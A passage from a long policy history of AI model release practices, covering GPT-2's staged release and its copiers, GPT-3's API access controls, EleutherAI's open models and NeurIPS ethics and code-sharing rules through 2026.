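| Hugging Face, May 2019 | Its own version of GPT-2 | Anything larger than OpenAI had released | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had used (an employee) |
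| Facebook and Harvard, June 2019 | 1.4B model, for research on detection | Weights | Unknown |
| NVIDIA, August 2019 | Megatron, 8.3B | Weights | Fear of bad press (Cameron, of OpenAI) |
| AI21, 2019 | A text generator like GPT-2 | Anything larger than OpenAI had released | Respect for colleagues (the company) |
| Google, January 2020 | 2.6B chatbot | Weights and a public demonstration | Safety and bias (the company) |
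| Microsoft, February 2020 | Turing-NLG, 17B | Weights | Concern about generated text (Cameron) |

Few of these groups clearly shared OpenAI's view of the danger. AI21, an Israeli company, wrote that people overemphasised the risk of fake news and that it was not sure anyone could suppress the technology, but it still followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which was committed to open research, also assumed that OpenAI would publish soon. Groups can hold back for a few months out of courtesy when they expect the wait to end, but these groups would probably not have observed an indefinite ban.

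The evidence that fear of bad press held companies back is weaker. It comes mainly from Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, who believed OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about misuse to change what other companies dared to do. Cameron had some interest in believing this, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers at the large companies. NVIDIA may have feared bad headlines, or it may have had little to gain from posting the weights.

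Google is the clearest case of a company citing harm as a reason to withhold a chatbot, though it said it might release the weights within months. By then OpenAI had published all of GPT-2, so neither Google nor Microsoft was waiting for that. Google had also provided free compute for copies of GPT-2 only months before it declined to release its own chatbot. A company's research laboratory and cloud business can easily have different interests, and nobody appears to have reconciled them at Google.

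A company that decided to wait could make its researchers comply. The large laboratories reviewed papers internally before publication and employed lawyers, press officers and policy staff to worry about the risks of publishing. Policy staff at different companies also talked to one another. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for possible misuse before publishing them. They did not agree, but a manager from a major laboratory left wanting to look into adding such a check. A European doctoral student told Shevlane that a company paying someone $200,000 a year can demand that they follow its norms, while universities are too scattered for anyone to impose norms on them.

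Universities and companies were already behaving differently. Most of those who copied GPT-2 were students or university researchers, and most of those who waited were companies, though Salesforce and the Harvard researchers were exceptions. Companies had managers who could say no and reputations that a single release could damage, while a student had much less to lose and could quickly become known. These incentives probably explain the split better than differences of opinion do, since university and company researchers gave similar answers about sharing in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

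### Does release help defenders?

The copiers borrowed their main argument from computer security. They reasoned that attackers will discover a weakness anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders from studying it. OpenAI had drawn on the same field when it called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Gokaslan objected that security researchers typically delay publication for only about a month.

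Shevlane and Dafoe examined when this reasoning holds. Publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders only if a remedy exists and people can afford to adopt it. Software flaws meet these conditions well, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and the internet delivers it to users automatically. Locks meet them poorly. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the system.

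In their view, misuse of AI is often more like the problem with locks, because it exploits the way people deal with one another. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Readers who learn to distrust machine-written news may also come to distrust accurate news.

The copiers' answer was detection, but Grover's results give reasons to doubt it. When its makers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector trained on many of them. A propagandist with access to a public detector can filter articles the same way. The detector's 92% accuracy was also well below the 99.9% or more that OpenAI thought a public detector would need.

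Zellers's point about money is harder to answer. Training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, so he expected serious adversaries to build something bigger instead of downloading his. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that all possible attackers count, including the many with less talent and compute. A release most helps people who can use a model but can't make one. The two also reject the arguments that somebody else will soon publish the same work and that a release adds little to what is already public. The Grover team gave the second argument as its reason for posting its largest model. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision the whole field ought to make.

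These less capable attackers did little with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums and found that the people who discussed misusing the model understood little about machine learning and seemed unable to carry out their plans. State-backed groups could have trained their own models.

Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and it leaves out the scientific benefits of publishing. Still, they give good reasons not to assume that releasing an AI model favours defenders, as disclosing a software flaw often does. Their argument is much weaker against sharing models only with researchers. Shevlane asked Zellers whether handing the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers agreed that it would not, and said he would give the guns to researchers. The Facebook and Harvard team had taken roughly this approach when it studied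 detection with a large model that it never posted.

### A delay of four to seven months

Shevlane judges the staged release a "partial success" because about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The students' copy appeared just over six months after OpenAI's announcement, and the largest Grover and CTRL followed in September. A fraudster with a plausible name might have got Grover by emailing Zellers in June, which would make the delay about four months.

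Other groups' restraint explains only part of this. The Grover team was still building its model until late May. For the next three months it had a generator as large as the largest GPT-2 and chose not to post it. Those three months are the best measure of what the new norm achieved. After the Brown students' release, OpenAI held back its own largest model for another two and a half months, with less and less effect. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to publish it in November.

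Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm, because OpenAI found so little misuse. OpenAI also had to choose its release dates with limited information. Laboratories usually keep unpublished work private, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were "largely unable" to learn how far other groups had got with their copies. Neither the Brown students nor Salesforce consulted OpenAI's policy staff before publishing.

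Gokaslan thought GPT-2 was too cheap to copy for staged release to work, and copying such models kept getting cheaper. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). Fewer people could copy a model that cost far more than GPT-2, so its owner would depend less on others choosing to hold back.

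## GPT-3 is sold as a service instead of published, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Its design was barely different from GPT-2's, but it was far more expensive to copy. The largest version had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took more than 100 times as much computation to train. OpenAI published a detailed paper but not the weights. In June it launched its first commercial product, an API (application programming interface) through which approved users could send text to the model and receive its replies.

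GPT-3 was also easier to use remotely. To get good results on a particular task, users of earlier models such as BERT had to fine-tune their own copy. With GPT-3, they could often just describe the task and add a few examples. In one case from the paper, the user asks GPT-3 to translate English into French, gives "sea otter" and its translation "loutre de mer" as an example, and then enters "cheese". GPT-3 should answer "fromage". Shevlane argues that this helped make a remote service practical, because users who do not have to alter a model have less need for their own copy.

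### A long paper without the model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave other laboratories much of what they needed to build a similar model. It listed the training data, along with the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings for eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million weights to 175 billion. About 60% of the text came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, 22% from an enlarged version of GPT-2's WebText, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. But OpenAI did not post the training code, the assembled dataset or the weights of even the smallest version, although it had released a small GPT-2 the day it announced that model.

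There was still little evidence of misuse. Brown and colleagues were still watching forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and had seen fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful use. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The researchers were more concerned about later models, which they expected to be reliable enough to interest criminals and propagandists. Readers already found it hard to tell GPT-3's news articles from ones written by people.

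Some OpenAI staff worried that the paper would encourage other laboratories to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that OpenAI delayed the paper by some months for this reason. The staff then tried to make it "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, and published no blog post about it.

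In July 2020, early users of the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and within days the number of tweets about the model rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours.

### From an office tool to a product

The API started around January 2020 as a way for OpenAI's own researchers to try the model. Cameron recalled that colleagues soon realised it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and a product would also help its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019. Robin, from the policy team, saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

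OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open models. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Small businesses could not afford to run such large models themselves. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, but could not change access to a model once people had downloaded it. The service began as a free two-month trial for selected users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

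It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's decision was about danger and how much it was about money, because both were reasons to control who used the model. A company needs that control to charge for access, and can also use it to stop misuse. Shevlane allows that the plan may have been mainly a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive and said that it would expand its cloud platform in a way that "democratizes AI technology". OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" in its notice, and told customers they would keep their access through the API. As far as Shevlane knew, nobody outside the two companies had the model itself. OpenAI had therefore shared GPT-3 more fully with its main investor than with any university. The licence probably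 added little risk of misuse, since OpenAI had trained the model on Microsoft's computers, but it is the clearest sign that commercial interests helped decide who got what kind of access.

### What the owner of an API can do

Because an API keeps the weights on the owner's computers, Shevlane describes it as treating a model as a tool, not as information.

He illustrates the difference with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot based on GPT-2. Microsoft feared the chatbot would produce offensive replies, so it posted the model without the code for retrieving its replies. Users couldn't use the chatbot without replacing the missing code, but once they found a substitute online, Microsoft couldn't restrict them to harmless uses.

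Offering GPT-3 through an API let OpenAI refuse users. During the trial, people had to apply for access, and tens of thousands did. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 but still served only approved countries. In March 2022 there were 152, not including China or Russia.

OpenAI could also forbid particular uses. Developers had to submit each application for review before launching it, and OpenAI asked who would use it, how freely users could generate text and how the developer would prevent misuse. It ruled out applications for posting on social media, targeting advertisements, dealing with politics or advising people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry. It also considered it risky to use GPT-3 to classify people by protected characteristics or to extract personal information from data. GPT-2 could probably have done several of these things too, but Shevlane suggests that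 laboratories pay most attention to the risks they have some means of controlling.

OpenAI could monitor applications once they were running. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, far more than people could read, so OpenAI built software to flag suspicious text, including political propaganda. In April OpenAI discovered that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked the game's developers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop" and that the monitoring invaded their privacy.

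Robin admitted that this misuse had surprised OpenAI, which had been better prepared for political content. But OpenAI could change its rules after seeing how people used the model, so it could offer the largest version immediately and tighten the conditions later, rather than start with small versions as it had with GPT-2.

Finally, OpenAI could withdraw access, and the user would have no copy of the model to keep using. Someone with enough of the model's output could train an imitation, especially if they also had the full probabilities for each next word. To prevent this, OpenAI limited how much text customers could generate and, by default, showed them only the model's five most likely choices for each next word.

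These controls did not stop Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley. He had no access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, but a doctoral student with access ran his prompts for him. For about two weeks Porr posted the resulting self-help articles online without saying that a machine had written them, and one became the top post on Hacker News, a popular technology forum. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped on his own. He pointed out that nothing in the text looked like misuse. OpenAI could not see where he posted the articles or that he hid their source, which is what made them deceptive.

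### The cost of making a copy

OpenAI's rules would have had little effect if people could download an equivalent model elsewhere. The cost of computation delayed this. Shevlane cites an estimate that training GPT-2 took 2.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, or 124 times as many. Reproducing GPT-2 cost $25,000 to $50,000 at cloud prices. At the same price per operation, GPT-3 would cost $3.1 million to $6.2 million, which fits the common estimate of $5 million. Higher estimates put the final training run at about $12 million and the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, at about $49 million.

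GPT-3 was also harder to copy than GPT-2. Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 alone as a student, described the job as "plug the parts together". GPT-2 fitted on a single graphics processor, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which took a team of skilled engineers. Just running the finished model required hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Few universities could afford to build a model like GPT-3, and they had little reason to try. The head of engineering at one North American university told Cameron that his institution spread its costs over many papers, so it could not easily spend millions on a project that would yield only one paper. When the GPT-3 paper won an award at NeurIPS in 2020, a researcher complained on Twitter that no academic lab could have won it for that work.

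Companies could afford to build models like GPT-3. DeepMind, Google's sister company, had a better model called Gopher by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, and by September 2022 there were about a dozen models comparable to GPT-3. Nearly all came from companies or from groups with company or government support. Plenty of organisations could therefore have undermined OpenAI's rules, but students and university researchers, who had published most of the copies of GPT-2, were no longer among them, and the companies mostly kept their models private or sold access. AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere ran APIs with usage rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use mistakenly linked the company's name to OpenAI's charter.

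Outside researchers waited about two years to obtain the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3, whereas the wait for GPT-2 was four to seven months. Cameron had expected "a year, at best". Cost therefore reduced the number of possible copiers and left mainly companies that could hope to earn their money back.

This protection was temporary for any one model. Better processors had cut the cost of a training run like GPT-3's to roughly $1.7 million by 2022. But Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold in five years, so a leading company that keeps replacing its best model can stay out of most copiers' reach.

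### Who should make the rules?

Selling GPT-3 as a service was the opposite of what OpenAI's founders had planned in 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman said they wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone". When an interviewer asked whether this would help a villain, Altman answered that many AIs controlled by many people would probably restrain the occasional bad one, and that a single dominant AI was more dangerous.

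Critics of the API objected that it concentrated power in one company. OpenAI decided which political, medical and sexual uses of GPT-3 were acceptable in about 150 countries, and it could change those decisions at any time. Cameron partly agreed, telling Shevlane that small companies should not make such decisions but that OpenAI had to "in the absence of any decent regulatory regime or norms".

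Shevlane accepts that the API gives a company power but argues that it also gives governments something to regulate. His example is the European Union's draft AI Act, which placed duties on the "provider" that puts an AI system on the market, including duties about how it collects training data. If a research group posts a language model and a company builds a product with it, the company is selling a system without having collected most of its training data, and the group that collected the data is selling nothing. This makes it hard to hold either one legally responsible for the whole system. If the group offers its model only through an API, it can limit access to researchers or accept the legal duties that come with commercial use. A regulator can also order one API owner to block a forbidden use, which is easier than searching the market for thousands of products.

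He also disputes the idea that giving more people a technology makes it democratic. Those who gain may include police forces and others who already have a lot of power, and owning a copy of a model doesn't give anyone a say in how others use theirs.

This is a good argument about what governments could do, but no government was overseeing the API in this way in 2020 and 2021, so the critics were right at the time about who held the power. A regulator would also need to know how people used the model, and Shevlane notes that OpenAI, which was in the best position to know, had published no general analysis of GPT-3's applications. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, so his remark may have had as much to do with competition as with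 democracy.

### What academics could study

Many more academics could use GPT-3 than had received the unreleased versions of GPT-2. About four months after the API's launch, more than 15 universities had joined a programme that gave researchers free access, compared with four research partners for GPT-2. Because researchers used the model through the API, OpenAI no longer had to trust each partner to keep a copy safe. But tens of thousands of people had applied, and in September 2020 OpenAI was accepting very few and giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Personal contacts helped, as when one researcher complained on Twitter about being left out and the next day thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for access. From November 2021, researchers in approved countries could sign up without individual approval.

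Outside researchers learned a good deal about GPT-3 from prompts alone. Shevlane lists studies of how well it solved school mathematics problems, how truthfully it answered questions and how often it associated Muslims with violence. Other researchers examined why examples in a prompt improve its answers. One group argued that GPT-3's success with a few examples depended partly on researchers having tried many prompts first. Outside users also got much better code from the model than OpenAI's staff had. From December 2021, users could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data, but the resulting model stayed on OpenAI's servers.

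Other kinds of research remained difficult or impossible, as Shevlane found.

| What researchers lacked | What this prevented or limited |
|---|---|
| Unlimited use | Large experiments, because researchers had to ration a monthly quota |
| The weights and the activity inside the model | Explaining how the model arrives at an answer |
| Freedom to alter the weights directly | Testing what one part of the model does by changing it |
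| The training data | Checking whether an impressive answer was new or copied from the web |
| Versions saved during training | Finding out when and how an ability appeared |

Robin thought the loss was smaller in practice than it seemed, because researchers still understood so little about small models that those studying a model's inner workings did not need the largest one. This is a fair point about inner workings but not about the training data, which OpenAI could have let researchers search without giving them a copy. Quotas also affected researchers who only wanted to send prompts. One group with free access became the API's third-biggest user for a couple of weeks, and OpenAI had to tell it how much its experiments were costing.

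### EleutherAI's case for open copies

Leahy wanted researchers to have the model itself. He had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, but by 2021 he was a leading member of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that was trying to replicate GPT-3 and give it away.

Leahy's reasons were about safety. He considered GPT-3 an early step towards AGI and expected later systems to be extremely dangerous, even in the hands of well-meaning people, because nobody knew how to make them reliably follow human intentions. This is called the alignment problem, and he thought researchers, including those without much money, needed to look inside large models to solve it. He told Shevlane that he hardly thought about misuse by comparison, because it makes little difference whether good or bad people own a system that nobody can control.

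He was also angry with OpenAI for publishing the GPT-3 paper. He said most researchers had thought it silly to simply make models larger until the paper showed them that it worked. He called this potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". He thought nearly all the damage was done on the day the paper appeared, so withholding the weights afterwards prevented little harm while denying safety researchers access.

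OpenAI's staff were more worried about misuse. Robin feared that an open model would let people avoid OpenAI's rules, such as the requirement to keep a human in charge of an application and the ban on certain malicious uses. The disagreement depends partly on which danger is closer. Leahy's argument is strongest if uncontrollable systems are near and research on today's models will help control them. If such systems are far off, people will have years to misuse an open model.

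EleutherAI's main difficulty was getting enough hardware. Like Leahy in 2019, it began with free processors from a Google programme. Google could not spare enough of them for a model as large as GPT-3, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up on that goal. In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI, wrote that Google was promoting responsible AI while helping others to release models in a way that let Google "sidestep accountability". A member of EleutherAI replied that the head of Google's programme knew exactly what the group was doing.

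Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered EleutherAI a deal. EleutherAI would test CoreWeave's equipment and advise the company on what to buy, and in return could train its model on the equipment and release the model for free. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the processors, and in April 2021 Leahy said the project was still waiting for them.

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights, in March 2021 and GPT-J, with 6 billion, that summer. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was about two years old and still nearly nine times as large. Even so, people complained to EleutherAI that the 2.7-billion-weight model was too big for them to use, and Leahy conceded that an API was in some ways more open than weights that few people could run.

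EleutherAI did not replicate GPT-3, but it enabled some research that could not be done through the API. Its members trained simple programs to detect qualities such as rudeness or humour from the activity in each layer of a model. Detection improved in the deeper layers and then collapsed in the last one, which suggested that the model discards much of this information just before it outputs a word. If Robin was right that researchers could still learn a lot from small models, EleutherAI's releases served safety research well and added less risk than a full copy of GPT-3 would have.

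### How much the papers gave away

Developers of other large models mostly followed OpenAI in publishing the method and withholding the weights. Of nine such models from these years, nearly all came with a paper describing the design and training settings, but five came without training code, and only GPT-NeoX-20B came with its full training data. Publishing the details made companies' results more credible and helped them recruit researchers who wanted recognition. They withheld the weights for reasons that included profit and fear of misuse. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that ethical concerns were the most important reason at Google, and that her managers were genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands.

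The published details helped copiers. EleutherAI used settings from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to search for its own for a model with 20 billion weights. Knowing the settings might save around 8% of the computing cost of a full copy of GPT-3, though the saving could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have finished about two months sooner. The lack of ready-made training data probably delayed it by another month. These are rough guesses, but even the larger ones are small compared with the two years it took for the weights of a comparable model to reach outside researchers.

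OpenAI kept control of GPT-3, but it also showed its wealthiest competitors that a larger model was worth the money. The most useful information for them may have been that GPT-3 worked at all. This knowledge may have brought forward DeepMind and Google's work on larger models by six months, although the figure could be anywhere from one month to eighteen. The API may have added to the effect, because its users' demonstrations drew far more attention than the paper had.

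## Conference and journal rules on harm and on sharing, 2018 to 2026

While OpenAI was deciding who could use its models, AI research conferences were starting to expect authors to share more, so that other researchers could check their results, and to consider the harm their work might do. Different people pushed for the two changes, and at first they said little about what an author should do when the two conflicted.

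### Code that others can check

In the winter of 2019, around the time OpenAI announced GPT-2, the NeurIPS board approved a new policy on code. The conference would "expect (but not require)" authors to provide code with any accepted paper that reported experiments on a new algorithm. Authors could wait to provide it until the final version was due, so reviewers often judged a paper without seeing its code.

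The organisers worried that researchers could not reproduce each other's results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. So large a gap suggests that the papers often left out something other researchers needed, although authors who knew their results were sound may also have been more willing to help.

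The policy seems to have worked without forcing authors to release code. Fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018, and about 74% did in 2019. ICML had told authors in 2019 that it would consider whether code was available when choosing papers, and its figure was 67%. University authors were more likely than company authors to release code, but most company papers also had code by the final deadline. Of the 5,298 reviewers who reported that a paper came with code, 2,255 looked at it and 1,315 found it useful.

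Pineau and colleagues list the objections they heard most often. Some authors had confidential data, such as medical records, or code that belonged to their employer. Some experiments needed too much compute for anyone to repeat. People who reuse code may also repeat its mistakes. Misuse is not on the list, although researchers were arguing about GPT-2 in the same months. Pineau and colleagues answered the objection about compute by pointing out that other groups had reproduced BERT within months. That answer was much weaker a year later, after GPT-3, which outsiders could not match for about two years.

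### A proposal to make authors discuss harm

The push to consider harm came from twelve computing researchers, most of them at universities, who published a proposal in 2018. A later edition, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), criticizes computer scientists for advertising the benefits of their work and ignoring the damage, and compares them to doctors who write about a treatment without mentioning its side effects. The researchers wanted reviewers to insist that every paper discuss its reasonably foreseeable effects on society, both good and bad, with supporting evidence. To begin with, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant news coverage.

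Hecht and colleagues wanted conferences to publish a paper even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. But they thought a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion, as a plagiarist does. They were stricter about grant proposals, arguing that taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They expected some authors to paste in stock phrases, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing. Their proposal covered what researchers wrote and which projects they chose, but gave no guidance on when to withhold code or a model.

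### How NeurIPS reviewed ethics in 2020

NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea for its 2020 conference. One of the organisers, whom Shevlane calls Taylor, told him that complaints about a few papers from the year before had prompted the change. Taylor's example was a program that drew a person's face from a recording of their voice, which a well-known AI ethics researcher denounced on Twitter as transphobic. Shevlane mentions another 2019 paper criticised on Twitter, which predicted whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication and altered politicians' faces to look more left-wing or right-wing. Critics objected to the assumptions behind both papers, whereas OpenAI had feared that strangers would misuse a powerful text generator.

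The organisers required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. The organisers also introduced a separate ethics review of papers that the ordinary reviewers flagged as possibly harmful. They recruited 22 ethics reviewers, partly through AI fairness researchers and company ethics teams. These reviewers saw a flagged paper only if it was likely to be accepted on scientific grounds. A paper could not be rejected for a poor impact statement, though a good one might help a paper that raised concerns to be accepted.

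Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers in 2020, and the conference rejected four of them. It accepted about 1,900 papers in all.

### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". A quarter of the papers on theory did so, compared with 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. They call this measure crude because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. However, a separate study of 300 statements also found that some authors mentioned no harm.

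University and company authors opted out at similar rates: 11% of papers by university authors alone and 7% of papers by company authors alone, though the 7% is only eight papers. Nearly a third of all papers had authors from both. Companies may still have influenced what the statements said. Several people told Shevlane that company lawyers and press officers would check them, because a journalist could easily turn a frank statement into a headline.

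OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, covering misuse, bias and energy use. Some of its authors had worked mainly on these questions, and few university groups could afford such specialists. OpenAI responded more fully than anyone else to the new demand to discuss harm, but it gave outsiders less to check because reviewers could not download the model.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) analysed 50 responses to a survey of NeurIPS authors. Just under half had spent less than an hour on their broader impact statement, and the vast majority had spent less than two. One respondent called it "one more burden" on overworked researchers, and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the effects of their work, and 16% had asked someone else for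 help. Fifty volunteers cannot represent a conference this size, but the short statements suggest that such haste was common.

An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal blamed the review process, because authors who want their paper accepted avoid any opinion a reviewer might dislike. Khal worked on general methods for training neural networks and saw colleagues write that better methods might reduce carbon emissions. Khal thought they had seen the point on social media and assumed that reviewers expected it, without weighing the costs and benefits. A researcher who had worked on two studies of the statements wrote in a blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), that many were "fairly vacuous" and used words such as "privacy" and "fairness" but drew little on existing research about either.

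### Ethics review becomes a lesson for authors

In 2021, new organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a compulsory checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed everyone an extra page, but authors could use it for other material.

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review to 105 reviewers, who could now examine any flagged paper, even one likely to fail on scientific grounds. The organisers called the process educational and said they did not want to police submissions. They accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make changes, rejected one on ethical grounds, and rejected nearly 7,000 for scientific reasons. In its retrospective on the year, NeurIPS said that most of the problems its ethics reviewers raised were not serious enough to prevent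 publication.

Shevlane read the ethics reviews of 14 papers and found that authors could often satisfy the reviewers by rewriting a few paragraphs. One paper showed how to identify anonymous chess players from their style of play, and implied that the method would work for other behaviour, such as writing. The organisers were concerned that it could be used to identify anonymous people. The authors left the method unchanged but added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings like chess to understand the risks, and the conference accepted the paper.

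Another paper presented a way to steer the text that models such as GPT-2 produce. The ethics reviewers criticised its "general optimistic speculations" about the benefits, and one wrote that the authors had failed to acknowledge how hard it is to reduce the risks of these systems. The authors copied some of that reviewer's wording into the paper, which was accepted.

The reviewers found it easiest to deal with harm done during the research. When a team improved an image-recognition program with brain scans from monkeys, reviewers asked how the team had treated the monkeys. When another team used a headband to record people's brain activity and estimate their mental workload, reviewers asked about data protection, but not about what employers might do with such headbands. NeurIPS reported that in 2022 reviewers confirmed ethical problems in 31 submissions and judged four severe enough to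 recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Datasets became a major concern, and many of the issues raised that year were about consent, privacy and collecting data from websites.

### Could reviewers stop a dangerous model?

Shevlane concludes that paper review is poorly suited to stopping dangerous technology from spreading. Most NeurIPS papers improve a general method by a small amount, and nobody can trace a harm to just one of them. In 1986, researchers published backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. It became the basis of modern AI only decades later, so no reviewer at the time could have written a useful account of its impact.

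Reviewers who ask authors to discuss only their own paper can also lead them to leave out the largest risks. In a submission to the 2022 ICLR conference, the authors wrote that their work was relevant to building AGI, and that AGI might escape human control. After a reviewer asked them to address the implications of this particular paper, they replaced the passage with a statement that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

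Rejection is also too severe to use often. Researchers would revolt if an ethics panel turned away half of all papers. An AI safety researcher agreed with Shevlane that the most dangerous papers will often be the best ones, because they do the most to make AI more capable. The GPT-3 paper went through NeurIPS in the first year of ethics review and won a Best Paper award. Even after a rejection, authors can post their work elsewhere. Once a paper is out, they cannot see who uses the method or make them stop, whereas OpenAI could do both to some extent through its API.

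The timing of the review strengthens his case, because OpenAI had posted the GPT-3 paper months before the conference. NeurIPS could have denied the paper a prize but could not have kept the information from anyone. Physicists had tried a more ambitious scheme in 1939, when they arranged for the journal *Physical Review* to record the date it received papers about nuclear fission and publish them later, so that authors could keep their results private without losing their claim to have been first. The scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

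The small number of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The organisers chose to teach authors rather than filter papers, so their record does not show what a stricter panel could have done. GPT-3 is also an imperfect test, because OpenAI was already withholding the weights and the reviewers had no release to prevent. No one can count the projects that researchers dropped because they expected an awkward ethics review.

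Reviewers have the most influence when authors want the conference's approval and have not yet released their dataset or model, because reviewers can then make acceptance depend on how the authors share it. Shevlane's argument is therefore convincing for ideas and for models that companies announce themselves, but less convincing for the datasets and models that university groups release with their papers.

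### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics recommends that researchers release models with a high risk of misuse "with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", for example by requiring users to accept a code of conduct. In the next clauses, NeurIPS asks authors to make code, weights and settings accessible so that outsiders can examine the work, and to explain enough for others to reproduce the results.

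Authors with a risky model must reconcile these clauses themselves, because the code does not define high risk or specify which demand takes priority. Its example of a safeguard, a code of conduct, is weak because it may have no legal force, as with the one Salesforce attached to CTRL. A cautious author can still withhold the weights, because describing the method or the computing resources used is enough to satisfy the reproducibility clause.

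The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers allows the conference to reject a paper that violates the code, withdraw one it has already published, or inform the author's employer. But the clause on risky models is in a list of measures that the conference proposes, so an author who ignored it might not be in violation. The code is firmer on a few other subjects; for instance, the conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

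Authors must still complete the checklist, but they do not need a separate section on broader impacts. They may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. The conference encourages them to submit code for reviewers to inspect and asks them to link to the code publicly once the paper is accepted.

Ethics reviewers remain advisers to the ordinary programme committee, which alone accepts or rejects papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) explained that the committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. Each ethics reviewer handles up to five papers and suggests ways to reduce harm. Authors can choose whether to make the ethics review of an accepted paper public, so outsiders may no longer be able to study these reviews as fully as Shevlane did.

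The conference is stricter in its track for datasets and methods of evaluating AI. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in this track that code is mandatory when a paper's main contribution is a reusable program, such as a testing toolkit. Reviewers must normally be able to get a dataset without asking its authors. In rare cases, authors may restrict a dataset to people with suitable credentials for ethical or public-interest reasons, if an established and efficient system for checking those credentials exists. In one example given to reviewers, a dataset for testing child-safety measures seems to lack proper access controls. A reviewer who is unsure how to fix this should send the paper to ethics review.

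### Other conferences

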